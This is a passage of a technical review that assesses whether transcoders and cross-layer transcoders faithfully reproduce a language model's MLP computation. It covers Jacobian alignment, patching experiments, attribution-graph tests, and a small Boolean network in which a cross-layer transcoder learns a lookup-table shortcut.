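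Changes to training can also worsen a transcoder's reconstruction while improving its alignment. When Shabalin and Piotrowski changed the training of the $k=32$ transcoder in three ways that pulled its features towards neurons, the FVU rose from 0.195 to between 0.209 and 0.221, and alignment rose from 0.225 to between 0.230 and 0.238. These gains in alignment are too small to be strong evidence.

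Shabalin and Piotrowski report no chance baseline. Two unrelated random matrices of this size would typically have a cosine of about 1/2,560, or 0.0004, so even the lowest score is far above chance. A stricter baseline would pair the transcoder's Jacobian on one token with the MLP's on another. If that also gave 0.2, most of the measured alignment would reflect what the layer does on every token rather than its computation on a particular one. Before computing the cosine, the researchers divided out the normalisation weights, because at many layers fewer than ten neurons or features aligned with those weights would otherwise have dominated the result.

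### Features that copy neurons

Nearly all of the alignment of about 0.3 comes from features that resemble single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the encoder and decoder of the same neuron. A gated neuron has no fixed encoder, but it has an approximate one when it is strongly active. When $g_i$ is large, $\sigma$ returns its input almost unchanged and has a slope close to 1, so by the formula above, the neuron's gradient is about $u_i w_i^{gate} + g_i w_i^{up}$. If $u_i$ and $g_i$ are similar in size, this gradient points along $w_i^{up}+w_i^{gate}$ when $u_i$ is positive and along $w_i^{up}-w_i^{gate}$ when it is negative, so each neuron counts as two units.

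Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the features in the sparser Gemma Scope transcoder are neuron features, and they account for 63.8% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the shares are 37.1% and 82.8%. In most of the transcoders studied, neuron features account for a smaller share of activations in early layers.

When the researchers summed the outer products of the neuron features alone, the alignment matched that of the whole transcoder. The remaining features together had an alignment of only about 0.05 in the main analysis, and around 0.1 across all six Gemma Scope transcoders. The researchers conclude that these features explain little of the MLP's local behaviour.

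Part of this result follows from the definition. If a feature's encoder and decoder both have a cosine of at least 0.7 with a neuron's, their outer products have a cosine of at least 0.49, so features selected for resembling neurons were bound to match the Jacobian when those neurons were active. The low score of the other features is more informative, because a feature that combines several neurons can score as well as one that copies a single neuron. Suppose $n$ equally strong neurons are active, with orthogonal input and output directions, and one feature reads the average of their inputs and writes the average of their outputs. Its alignment with their joint Jacobian is $1/\sqrt n$, the same as for a feature that copies one of them.

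The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. The table gives the results for TopK transcoders with $k=64$.

| Features in the transcoder | Shared between runs | Neuron features | Both |
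|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About 90% of neuron features reappeared in the other run. Of the non-neuron features, about 9% reappeared in the smallest transcoder and about 1% in the largest. Many of these non-neuron features had hardly changed in training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, their encoders had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values.

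JumpReLU transcoders behaved differently. One with 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred between runs but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four in five of its stable features were not copies of neurons. The researchers do not explain the features that were not copies. Gemma Scope's transcoders also use JumpReLU, so the Jacobian result and the seed result come largely from different kinds of transcoder. Stability would not prove faithfulness in any case, because two transcoders trained on the same data with the same penalty could both memorise the same repeated input.

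A case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B raises another doubt about dismissing the less neuron-like features. The researchers found 87 features that write to the part of layer 18's output where the model represents sums. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 with decoders close to a neuron's lowered it to 75.2%, and subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Because subtracting all 87 did more damage than subtracting the 63, the other 24 seem to matter once the 63 are gone, although the researchers regard them as artefacts of incomplete training.

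For cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the researchers measured how much of a feature's writing goes to later layers. For a feature $f$ that reads at layer $\ell$, this ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\|W_{dec,f}^{\ell\to\ell'}\|^2}{\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\|W_{dec,f}^{\ell\to\ell'}\|^2} .$$

In the two open CLTs the researchers examined, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features unlike any neuron mostly had ratios above 0.8, while a group of neuron-like features in late layers had ratios around 0.5. This pattern produces the correlations of −0.59 to −0.93 mentioned earlier. They suggest that cross-layer connections are unfaithful to the original computation. That inference assumes that features unlike neurons fail to match the Jacobian in CLTs, as they did in per-layer transcoders, but nobody has measured this in CLTs. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about whether these features are faithful.

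### How close a match to want

Olah doubts that a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because he expects superposition to blur it. Suppose a network spreads one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. When only this concept is present, all ten neurons are active, and the Jacobian has one large singular value for the concept and nine small ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder with one feature for the concept would match only the large value, which Olah thinks is the correct behaviour.

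Such a transcoder could have a low score. Its alignment would be $1/\sqrt{1+9\times0.04}\approx0.86$ if each of the nine small values were a fifth of the large one, and about 0.55 if each were half of the large one. A penalty that raised the score would make the transcoder reproduce a by-product of how the network stores its concepts.

On this view, pruned neurons are not a neutral standard either. Some of their lead over transcoders may come from reproducing the blur, the part of the Jacobian that Olah would discard. The low score of the non-neuron features is harder to explain this way. If these features captured the concepts that the network spreads over several neurons, they should match the large singular values. Their alignment of 0.05 covers only 0.25% of the squared Jacobian, so almost all of the squared Jacobian would have to be blur for this explanation to hold.

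Without a limit, the objection could explain away any low score. One test would be to compare transcoders with only the leading singular directions of the MLP's Jacobian. High alignment in those directions and low alignment in the rest would support Olah's account, while low alignment in all directions would indicate that the transcoder computes something else.

Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only first-order agreement, not the response to interventions. The difference matters for JumpReLU features, whose thresholds do not appear in the Jacobian. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and a preactivation of 0.6. Based on its derivative, lowering the preactivation by 0.2 should reduce the activation to 0.4. But 0.4 is below the threshold, so the activation falls to zero, while the smooth neurons of the original MLP may change only slightly.

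## Tests on changed inputs and changed activations

A derivative describes only very small changes, so a transcoder with the right derivatives can still respond wrongly to larger ones. Researchers can test larger changes by giving the network a prompt unlike the transcoder's training text, or by keeping the prompt and editing activations inside the network. A new prompt changes many quantities at once. An edit can isolate one of them but, unlike a prompt, may put the network into a state that no text would produce.

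### Unfamiliar prompts

A transcoder feature that reads $q$ in place of $p$ causes reconstruction error when a prompt contains one direction without the other. Low error on unfamiliar prompts is therefore better evidence about mechanism than equally low error on familiar text. High error is harder to interpret, because the transcoder may have learned a wrong direction or may have no feature for something that was rare in its training data.

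The scrambled malware request produced high error, filling Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph with error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the prompt is so unlike typical text that a CLT will probably predict the model's activity poorly. At least anyone reading the graph could see that most of the explanation was missing. We cannot tell from the error nodes which of the two causes was responsible, or from a single prompt how often such failures occur.

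In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) measured how unfamiliar text affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They trained some SAEs only on the assistant's turns and others on both sides of the conversation, then tested both kinds on new turns. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the activations.

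| Layer | Trained on assistant turns, tested on assistant turns | Trained on assistant turns, tested on user turns | Trained on both, tested on user turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.237 | 0.355 | 0.167 |
| 11 | 0.144 | 0.281 | 0.131 |
| 16 | 0.123 | 0.294 | 0.122 |
| 21 | 0.088 | 0.272 | 0.101 |

The last column shows that user turns are not especially hard to reconstruct. An SAE trained without user turns made more than twice the error of one trained with them, even though the turns came from the same kind of conversation.

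A larger shift increased the error more. Der and colleagues mainly study a type of SAE that reconstructs the average activation over a whole turn. When they gave such an SAE the activations of single tokens, its error rose from 0.097 to 1.799, which is worse than the error of 1 that an SAE would have if it always returned zero.

These measurements make it likely that a transcoder's error also rises on unfamiliar text. They can't be used to estimate by how much, because a transcoder has a different task from an SAE.

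Whether a text is unfamiliar depends on the transcoder's training data, which may differ from the network's. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT for the 18-layer model on about 3 billion tokens and their largest for Haiku on about 16 billion. Language models are usually trained on far more, so a text the network has learned well may be absent from the transcoder's training data. In an online discussion, Lange, who has worked with CLTs, mentions an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on sequences the network has memorised, although these should be the simplest. A mismatch in training data is one possible cause.

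An attribution graph describes one prompt, and the same behaviour may depend on different features in another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general feature for saying "during" that was active on all of them, but each feature fired on only some. The features also seemed to become more specific as the CLT grew. A feature that promotes "during" in one graph would therefore often be inactive on another prompt.

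Graphs also omit inactive features, which may become important when the prompt changes. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active unless features for a known person or a familiar question suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan leaves out the suppressed features by default, but they become active if the question is about the invented "Michael Batkin". Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing pairs of prompts and looking at features active on at least one prompt. They suggest that ablating features one at a time might uncover other inactive features that are close to firing.

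### Translating an edit into the network

Editing a PLT feature changes the network's MLP output at one layer. If the feature has activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$, multiplying its activation by $M$ means adding $(M-1)\,a\,d$ to that output. A CLT feature writes to several layers, and adding its contribution at each of them while the network runs can count the effect twice.

Suppose that a feature at layer 1 stands for some concept, and that when the concept is present, the MLP at layer 2 writes 1. The MLP at layer 3 doubles what layer 2 wrote, and the MLP at layer 4 copies what layer 3 wrote, so the three outputs are 1, 2 and 2. A CLT can reproduce them with one feature that has an activation of 1 and writes 1, 2 and 2 to the three layers. Without the concept, all three outputs should be 0. To remove it, a researcher might subtract the feature's contributions during the run. Layer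 2 then writes $1-1=0$. Layer 3 doubles this to get 0, and subtracting 2 leaves −2. Layer 4 copies the −2, and subtracting another 2 leaves −4.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem with constrained patching. They first run the network on the unedited prompt and store its MLP outputs and attention patterns. Then they choose a factor $M$ for the feature $s$ and a last layer $E$ for the edit. At every layer $m$ in the chosen range, up to and including $E$, they fix the MLP output at

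$$\tilde{y}^m = y^m + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to m},$$

where $y^m$ is the stored output. The network then runs on from layer $E$. The MLPs inside the range cannot react to the edit because their outputs are fixed, while those after $E$ compute theirs as usual. The attention patterns keep their stored values throughout. In the example, an edit with $M=0$ and $E=3$ sets the outputs of layers 2 and 3 to 0. Layer 4 copies the 0, so the result is correct.

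This method has its own difficulty, because the result depends on $E$. If the range ends at layer 5, an edit to a layer 1 feature can change the activation of a feature at layer 3, but the fixed MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least part of that change's later effects. If the range covers every layer, the network computes no new MLP outputs, so the experiment tests nothing.

The acronym prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", illustrates why no single choice of $E$ captures everything a feature does. The "Analytics" features influence the answer mostly through features at layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expect the effect of inhibiting an "Analytics" feature to level off before layer 13 as $E$ increases, then shrink as the range includes more of the features that pass the effect on.

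A second method, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range. The edit changes the residual stream, so later encoders compute new feature values, which change what is written back to the stream. At the end of the range, the researchers put the resulting residual stream into the network and run the remaining layers. Iterative patching includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching suppresses, but repeated encoding and decoding can make errors cascade. It is also a weaker test of the replacement model, because the replacement model itself computes the effects inside the range.

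### Effects that the set-up guarantees

Constrained patching is almost certain to confirm a direct edge in an attribution graph. Suppose the edit covers all the layers up to the point where the target feature reads. Every MLP output before that point is then either unchanged or changed by exactly the amount the researchers added. With attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed, the target's preactivation changes by

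$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,A_{s\to t},$$

where $A_{s\to t}$ is the edge weight in the graph. Setting $M=0$ removes exactly the contribution that the graph assigned to the source. A transcoder with random weights would pass this test too, because both sides of the equation come from the same encoder, decoder and attention patterns.

An edit's effect can differ from the prediction only where the network's own MLPs have to respond to the edit, so only the effects further along a chain of features are informative.

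Fixing the attention patterns narrows the test further. In the real network, an edit may change what later heads attend to, but the graph does not represent this effect. If a feature matters mainly because it directs attention, inhibiting it with the patterns frozen will do little. The graph also gives the feature little influence, so the experiment will seem to confirm the graph.

### Graph influence and ablation

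Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the influence scores in their graphs predict the effects of ablation. A node's influence on another node is the sum of the strengths of all paths from the first to the second, using the normalised edges described earlier. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions with and without the ablation. They used constrained patching and repeated the ablations with different ranges of layers.

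They then took logarithms and correlated this divergence with three possible predictors: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its total influence on the output. Influence predicted the effect of ablation best, followed by the direct edge and then the activation. This is some evidence for the longer paths in the graphs, because a score that includes them did better than the direct edges alone.

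The test does not show that individual paths are correct. Feature effects can differ by orders of magnitude, so a score that separates the few important features from the many trivial ones will correlate well with them on a logarithmic scale. KL divergence also doesn't indicate the direction of an effect, so the comparison cannot detect when a feature promotes a token that it suppresses in the graph.

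In a second test, again on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature in a graph and recorded the activations of the features downstream. They applied each ablation at the layer where the feature reads and at the next two layers. For each pair of features, they compared the influence in the graph with the absolute change in the downstream feature's activation, divided by its original value. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72. In three example graphs, few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse. The researchers were looking partly for self-correction, in which initially inactive components respond to an ablation and dampen its effect. The correlation suggests that self-correction did not generally outweigh the predicted effects.

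The 0.72 correlation combines pairs that test very different things. A change in the target is nearly guaranteed if the target reads within the edited range, but if it reads much later, the network's MLPs have to pass the change on. Separate correlations for near and distant pairs would show how much of the 0.72 comes from the distant ones.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of effects. If three pairs have graph influences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the ablations change the targets by 1%, 2% and 90%, the Spearman correlation is still 1. The researchers also used absolute values, so an ablation that raises a target's activation by 30% counts the same as one that lowers it by 30%. The test supports using graph influence to choose which features to investigate, but it gives only limited support for the graph's description of what each feature does.

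### Editing 36,000 edges

Der and colleagues ran many more interventions, on graphs made from SAE features. Each node is a feature at one of four layers of Qwen and covers a whole conversation turn instead of a single token. The weight of an edge from feature A to feature B comes from the gradient of B's average preactivation with respect to the residual stream in A's turn. They tested three types of SAE on 300 conversations and intervened on the 40 highest-weight edges in each of the resulting 900 graphs, for a total of 36,000 interventions.

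For each edge from A to B, Der and colleagues added a vector of length 1 along A's decoder direction at every token of A's turn and measured the change in B's preactivation. The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge almost 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% in every graph. The sizes of the changes also correlated with the edge weights, though less strongly in longer conversations. They attribute this decline to higher-order effects, which a gradient leaves out.

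They appear to have edited Qwen itself, since the method does not replace any of its MLPs. The experiment therefore compares Qwen's gradients with Qwen's own response to a small push. If a typical coordinate of its 3,584-dimensional residual stream had a size of about 1, the whole vector would have a length of about 60, and the push would be under 2% of that. If the gradient is correct and the push is small enough, the two should agree in sign.

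The experiment also tests only single edges, so it doesn't check whether a chain of features works as a graph shows. It leaves out weak edges, so it can't reveal whether the graphs miss real effects.

The correlations are hard to interpret because the edge weight and the measured effect are different quantities. For the turn-averaged SAEs, let $d_A$ be A's decoder direction, $g_t$ the gradient at token $t$, $\alpha_A$ the activation of A and $n_A$ the number of tokens in its turn. The weight and the first-order effect of the push are

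$$w = \frac{\alpha_A}{n_A}\sum_t d_A\cdot g_t, \qquad o \approx \sum_t d_A\cdot g_t .$$

The weight includes the feature's activation and is divided by the length of the turn, while the push has the same size for every feature and token. The correlation could therefore be below 1 even if the network were exactly linear. If longer conversations contain turns of more varied lengths, this difference could also explain part of the decline that the researchers attribute to higher-order effects.

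The 36,000 interventions thus support gradient-based edges as estimates of small, direct effects within a network. The experiment did not include a transcoder, so it gives no evidence that a transcoder computes in the same way as the MLP it replaces.

### The same edit in both models

In their third test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in the network and in the local replacement model, then compared how the later activations changed. Both models kept the attention patterns of the unedited prompt. Features in the replacement model that had been inactive could become active.

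The stored errors make the replacement agree with the network on the unedited prompt, but they can't produce agreement about the effects of a perturbation. Let $\Delta_N$ be the change in the network's activations at some later layer between an unperturbed and a perturbed run, and let $\Delta_R$ be the corresponding change in the replacement. The stored errors are the same constants in both of the replacement's runs, so they add nothing directly to $\Delta_R$. How well $\Delta_R$ matches $\Delta_N$ therefore depends on how the features respond.

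The researchers perturbed one token position at a time by adding a feature's encoder direction to the residual stream, adding a random direction, or changing the activation of an earlier feature. Random directions may fall where the network is relatively inactive, and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder directions. The researchers consider changes to earlier features closest to those that occur in normal use.

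One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. When earlier features were edited using the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, the cosine similarity one layer later was between about 0.6 and 0.8, depending on where the edit was made. Agreement then fell with depth, as the direction of the change drifted gradually and its size became badly inaccurate.

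The two measures are connected. If the error is normalised by the squared length of the network's change, $c$ is the cosine and $s$ is the length of the replacement's change relative to the network's, then

$$\frac{\|\Delta_R-\Delta_N\|^2}{\|\Delta_N\|^2} = 1 - 2cs + s^2 .$$

With $c=0.8$ and $s=1$ this gives an error of 0.4, so the reported averages are consistent with a replacement whose response is about the right size after one layer. If the response were three times too large with the same cosine, the error would be 5.2, whereas predicting no change would give an error of 1. A replacement can therefore predict the direction of an effect fairly well but get its size so wrong that predicting no change would give a smaller error.

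A cosine of 0.8 after one layer may be less impressive than it sounds. If the researchers compared residual streams, both models carry the added vector forward whether or not their MLPs respond to it. Suppose the added vector has length 1 and the network's MLP responds with a change of length 0.75 at right angles to it. A replacement that did not respond at all would then have a cosine of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.75^2}} = 0.8$$

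and an error of 0.36. The real MLP responses may be much smaller or larger than this, so the calculation does not show that the transcoders failed to respond. Reporting the score of an unresponsive replacement would make it possible to tell how much of the agreement they had earned.

### Per-layer transcoders and larger transcoders

PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosines in this test. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the edit, but in the largest models their errors grew slightly faster over several layers. Because the squared error depends on the size of the perturbation, the researchers scaled each edit at layer 5 to change layer 6 by the same proportion.

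A CLT's higher initial error may come from its structure. A CLT reconstructs the output of layer 6 partly from features at earlier layers, and features that read the stream before the edit are unaffected by it. The network's MLP at layer 6, however, reads the whole edited stream, as a PLT does. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs do better over longer distances because their cross-layer connections allow shorter paths. As with output agreement, this advantage does not necessarily mean that a CLT follows the network's own steps more closely.

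As CLTs grew, they predicted the magnitude of the response less accurately, and the largest ones were also slightly less accurate about its direction. Larger CLTs did better on reconstruction error, top-token agreement and the graph scores, so selecting a CLT by those measures alone could favour one that predicts the effects of edits less well. This decline resembles the apparent fall in Jacobian alignment as transcoders grow, although the tests were different.

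Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation denominators cause much of the error in the size of the response. In the network, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream also increases the denominator that normalises the next module's input, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the original number. If this inflated the response by 20% at each layer, the response would be about six times too large after ten layers. If they are right, part of the disagreement comes from how researchers build the local model and not from what the transcoder learned. Freezing the denominators in the network as well would test this. The explanation seems incomplete, though, because the denominators are frozen for every size of CLT and the larger ones still did worse.

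### Steering in the case studies

The falling agreement seems at odds with the individual case studies, where interventions mostly turned out as expected from the graphs. In one of the most informative, Haiku answers "36+59=", and the graph shows one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues inhibited features for the last digit of either number. This suppressed the later features along the last-digit path, including those for sums ending in 5, and left the path for approximate size mostly intact. Inhibiting the features for approximate size produced the opposite pattern. These results support the graph more strongly than a change in the answer alone would, because they also matched it in what stayed the same, and many of the affected features lay several steps from the inhibited ones.

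The exact outputs match the graph less closely. The model answered 98 when the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, and 91 when they suppressed those for the final 9 of 59. The first answer could mean that the model kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, the second answer should have been 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns.

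The steering was also unusually strong. To change the model's predictions noticeably, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations instead of zero. When they introduced a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often activated it much more strongly than normal. On the acronym prompt, multiplying the activation of the single feature that promotes "A" as the second letter by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, while multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect.

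The researchers suspect that their edits capture only part of the mechanism even when the graph is right. Suppose that the edited features carry a fraction $f$ of the signal for some concept, and that other features or the reconstruction error carry the rest. If effects add up linearly, cancelling the whole signal requires

$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{f}.$$

Multiplying the features' activations by −1 would cancel the signal if the features carried half of it, and multiplying by −5 would cancel it if they carried a sixth. But a large change might also alter the output when a feature plays a smaller role than the graph indicates, or a different one. Making equally large changes along the directions of unrelated features would help distinguish these explanations.

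Setting a sparse feature to a negative value also loses an advantage of setting it to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* showed that the results of ablating ordinary network components depend heavily on what researchers put in their place. Zero is a natural replacement for a sparse feature because the feature is zero on most tokens. JumpReLU cannot produce a negative value, so the network may respond to one in ways that have little to do with its usual computation.

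Keeping only the range of layers with the largest effect on the answer also makes a test more likely to succeed. Even if the effects of ten ranges varied randomly around zero, the largest would average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The researchers chose the range by its effect on the answer, so the selection has less direct influence on the other features in the graph. Changes in those features are therefore better evidence, provided they are knock-on effects.

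Ameisen and colleagues suspect that several factors explain why results were poorer in the general comparison than in the case studies. They describe their case-study validation as very coarse. They usually edited several related features together and checked only whether other features and outputs moved in the expected direction. The general comparison also measures the size of these changes, which the replacement model gets wrong much sooner than their direction. Editing features as a group can also hide errors, because the graph may be wrong about each feature but right about their combined effect. Ideally, the researchers would like to predict how editing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. They find their predictions reasonably good a few layers after an edit but much worse many layers after it.

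## Tests on small networks whose computation is known

When a PLT and a CLT give different graphs for the same language model, researchers have no known correct graph to compare them with. If they instead build a small network and choose its weights themselves, they know every intermediate value and what it causes, so they can compare a replacement's paths with the network's own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Lange and colleagues, applies this test to the Boolean network mentioned earlier.

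### A network with two steps

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The network has no attention, only two MLP layers that add their outputs to a residual stream. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

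The second layer has one:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a XOR b is true, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0; otherwise both are 0. The values $g$ and $h$ do the same for c XOR d. The sum of the four is therefore the number of true XORs, and $i$ is 1 only when both XORs are true.

| Input $(a,b,c,d)$ | $e$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | Sum minus 1 | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (true) |
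| $(1,-1,1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (false) |

In the first row, $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$ and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1-1-1) = 0$. In the second row, $c$ and $d$ are equal, so $g$ and $h$ are both $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$.

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so the four inputs are still present when the second layer runs. That layer's neuron has zero weight on them, so they affect $i$ only through $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

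### What the transcoders learned

Lange and colleagues trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 inputs. The CLT had 32 JumpReLU features per layer. Both kinds of transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, so comparing outputs or activations on these inputs cannot distinguish them.

The PLTs recovered the two steps. The encoder of the second-layer PLT had nonzero weights only for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and its features were active only on inputs that made the whole expression true.

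The CLT used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table, and activated no second-layer features on any input. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs for which the expression is true, and write the intermediate values and $i$ directly. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false, and cancel what the first four would otherwise write. One feature is active on each input for which the expression is true, and two or three on each input for which it is false. An attribution graph of this CLT would lead directly from the inputs to $i$, without passing through the intermediate values.

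A PLT can make the same error by reading the original inputs. Here, four features that each recognised one true input would reproduce $i$. On average 0.25 of these features would be active, the same as for a single feature that reads the intermediate values. A penalty on active features therefore does not favour the correct solution, and the PLTs' success here does not guarantee that they will succeed elsewhere. A PLT can go wrong on Olah's network with a repeated input.

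### Setting the intermediate values to zero

Editing the residual stream between the two layers reveals the CLT's error. For the true input $(1,-1,-1,1)$, the edit sets $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to zero after the first layer has run.

| Model | $i$ before the edit | $i$ after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 0 |
| PLTs | 1 | 0 |
| CLT | 1 | 1 |

In the network, $i$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$. The second-layer PLT reads only the four edited values, which are now the same as on the input $(1,1,1,1)$. It correctly returned 0 for that input, so it must return 0 again. The CLT's features read the inputs before the edit, so their contribution to the second layer's output does not change. Lange and colleagues report that cutting the link between the layers breaks the network, and the transcoders' responses in the table follow from the weights and activations they describe.

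A feature that writes to several layers is sometimes correct. Two consecutive layers can build up the same feature in parallel, without the later one using what the earlier one wrote, and a single CLT feature describes this "cross-layer superposition" well. Lange and colleagues propose cutting the link between the layers to distinguish it from a computation with several steps. If the behaviour survives, the layers were working in parallel, and if it breaks, the later layer depended on the earlier result. The directions of the outputs can also help distinguish the two cases. A layer that only amplifies a feature writes in nearly the same direction as the previous layer, whereas here $i$ is orthogonal to all four intermediate values.

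### Why the shortcut is cheap

In a CLT's sparsity penalty, a feature's decoder vectors count as one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length $w$ to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{w^2 + \dots + w^2} = w\sqrt{N}.$$

Separate features that wrote the same vectors, one at each layer, would have a total length of $Nw$. With 16 layers, the penalty counts a length of $4w$ for the single feature and $16w$ for the separate features. The flattening of the tanh function makes this difference larger. Once a first-layer feature is active, it can therefore write to later layers with little extra penalty. A transcoder that keeps a fixed number of active features has no penalty for the extra decoders.

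The Boolean network is small enough to directly compare a CLT that copies it with one that acts as a lookup table. Suppose that all values stay in their original units. The copy would have five features, one for each neuron. On $(1,-1,-1,1)$, the features for $e$, $h$ and $i$ would be active, and each would write a vector of length 1, for a total of 3. A lookup table could use one feature that writes all three values, with a concatenated length of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. Over all 16 inputs, the copy would average 1.25 active features. A table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs that produce a nonzero value would average 0.75.

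The CLT that Lange and colleagues describe in detail had an average of 2 active features, more than either of these, so the number of active features can't by itself explain why training arrived at this table instead of the true circuit. The researchers had standardised the activations, which changes the loss for each solution, and training may have stopped at a solution that did not have the lowest loss. They also found that the CLT skipped the second layer only with enough features and enough sparsity pressure. A shortcut can lower the training loss, but that does not fully explain the one they found.

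The proposed remedy is to penalise the sum of the separate decoder lengths, so that writing to $N$ layers incurs a penalty of $Nw$. Hansen tried this in CLTs for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models and reports little change in how L0 was spread across layers. It would not remove the incentive in the Boolean network either. The table feature for $(1,-1,-1,1)$ writes $e$ and $h$ to the first layer and $i$ to the second, so its separate lengths add up to $\sqrt2 + 1 \approx 2.41$. This is still below the true circuit's penalty of 3, because combining two values within the first layer also reduces the feature's penalty.

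Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, summed the lengths for crosscoders, a broader family of sparse models that read or write at several layers, but note that the joined length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. They recommend the joined length only where finding layer-specific features is unimportant, and a step that one layer performs on another's result is layer-specific. They also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, which would rule out long shortcuts in a CLT. The loss changed fairly evenly with the width of the window, so no narrow window kept most of the benefit. A window would not have helped in the Boolean network, where the shortcut spans only two layers.

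A larger model shows the pattern expected if features can write to additional layers with little overhead. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and kept the 360 highest-scoring features on each token, regardless of layer. Middle layers received the most, with a peak of 14.4 features at layer 16. These layers are also the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer was given ten features, the FVU was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 but only about 5–12% in the first few. Yet layer 3 received almost as many features as layer 16, at 13.8, while layer 36 received 0.90. Zhuo and colleagues argue that early layers receive so many because features there can write to all later layers with little overhead.

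Their scoring rule may add to the effect. It multiplies a feature's activation by the length of its joined decoder vectors, so a feature that writes to more layers ranks higher. But a CLT they trained with JumpReLU, which has no such ranking, had a similar profile with an even wider range, from 1.35 to 28.49 features. Features that the model really computes early and uses throughout would also give early layers a large share, so neither result shows that the CLTs skip steps. Lange and colleagues report similar evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma, which they call preliminary.

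### Objections to so small a test

With only 16 inputs, memorising every case is easy. If the network had $k$ pairs of inputs and required every XOR to be true, the twelve-feature table would grow to $4^k - 2^k$ features. For ten pairs, that is about a million features, whereas the true circuit would need 21. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger settings, which would force a CLT to learn more of the real steps.

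However, the sparsity penalty applies to active features and not to the total number of features, which reaches tens of millions in the largest CLTs. A single step in a language model may also combine only a few concepts, in which case a table for that step would stay small. It is unknown how many of a language model's steps combine so few.

A second concern is that the network's weights were set by hand. *InterpBench* (2024) raises this concern about transformers compiled from a written algorithm. Most of their weights and activations are zero, they have no superposition, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task. The Boolean network also has a separate direction for every value. This may make the true steps easier to find, which would make the CLT's failure more worrying, but superposition could also change which solutions have a low training loss, making the true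 steps either easier or harder to learn. *InterpBench* provides transformers trained to implement a known circuit, with weights and activations that resemble those of ordinary models. Training a CLT on one of these would be a more realistic test with a known answer.

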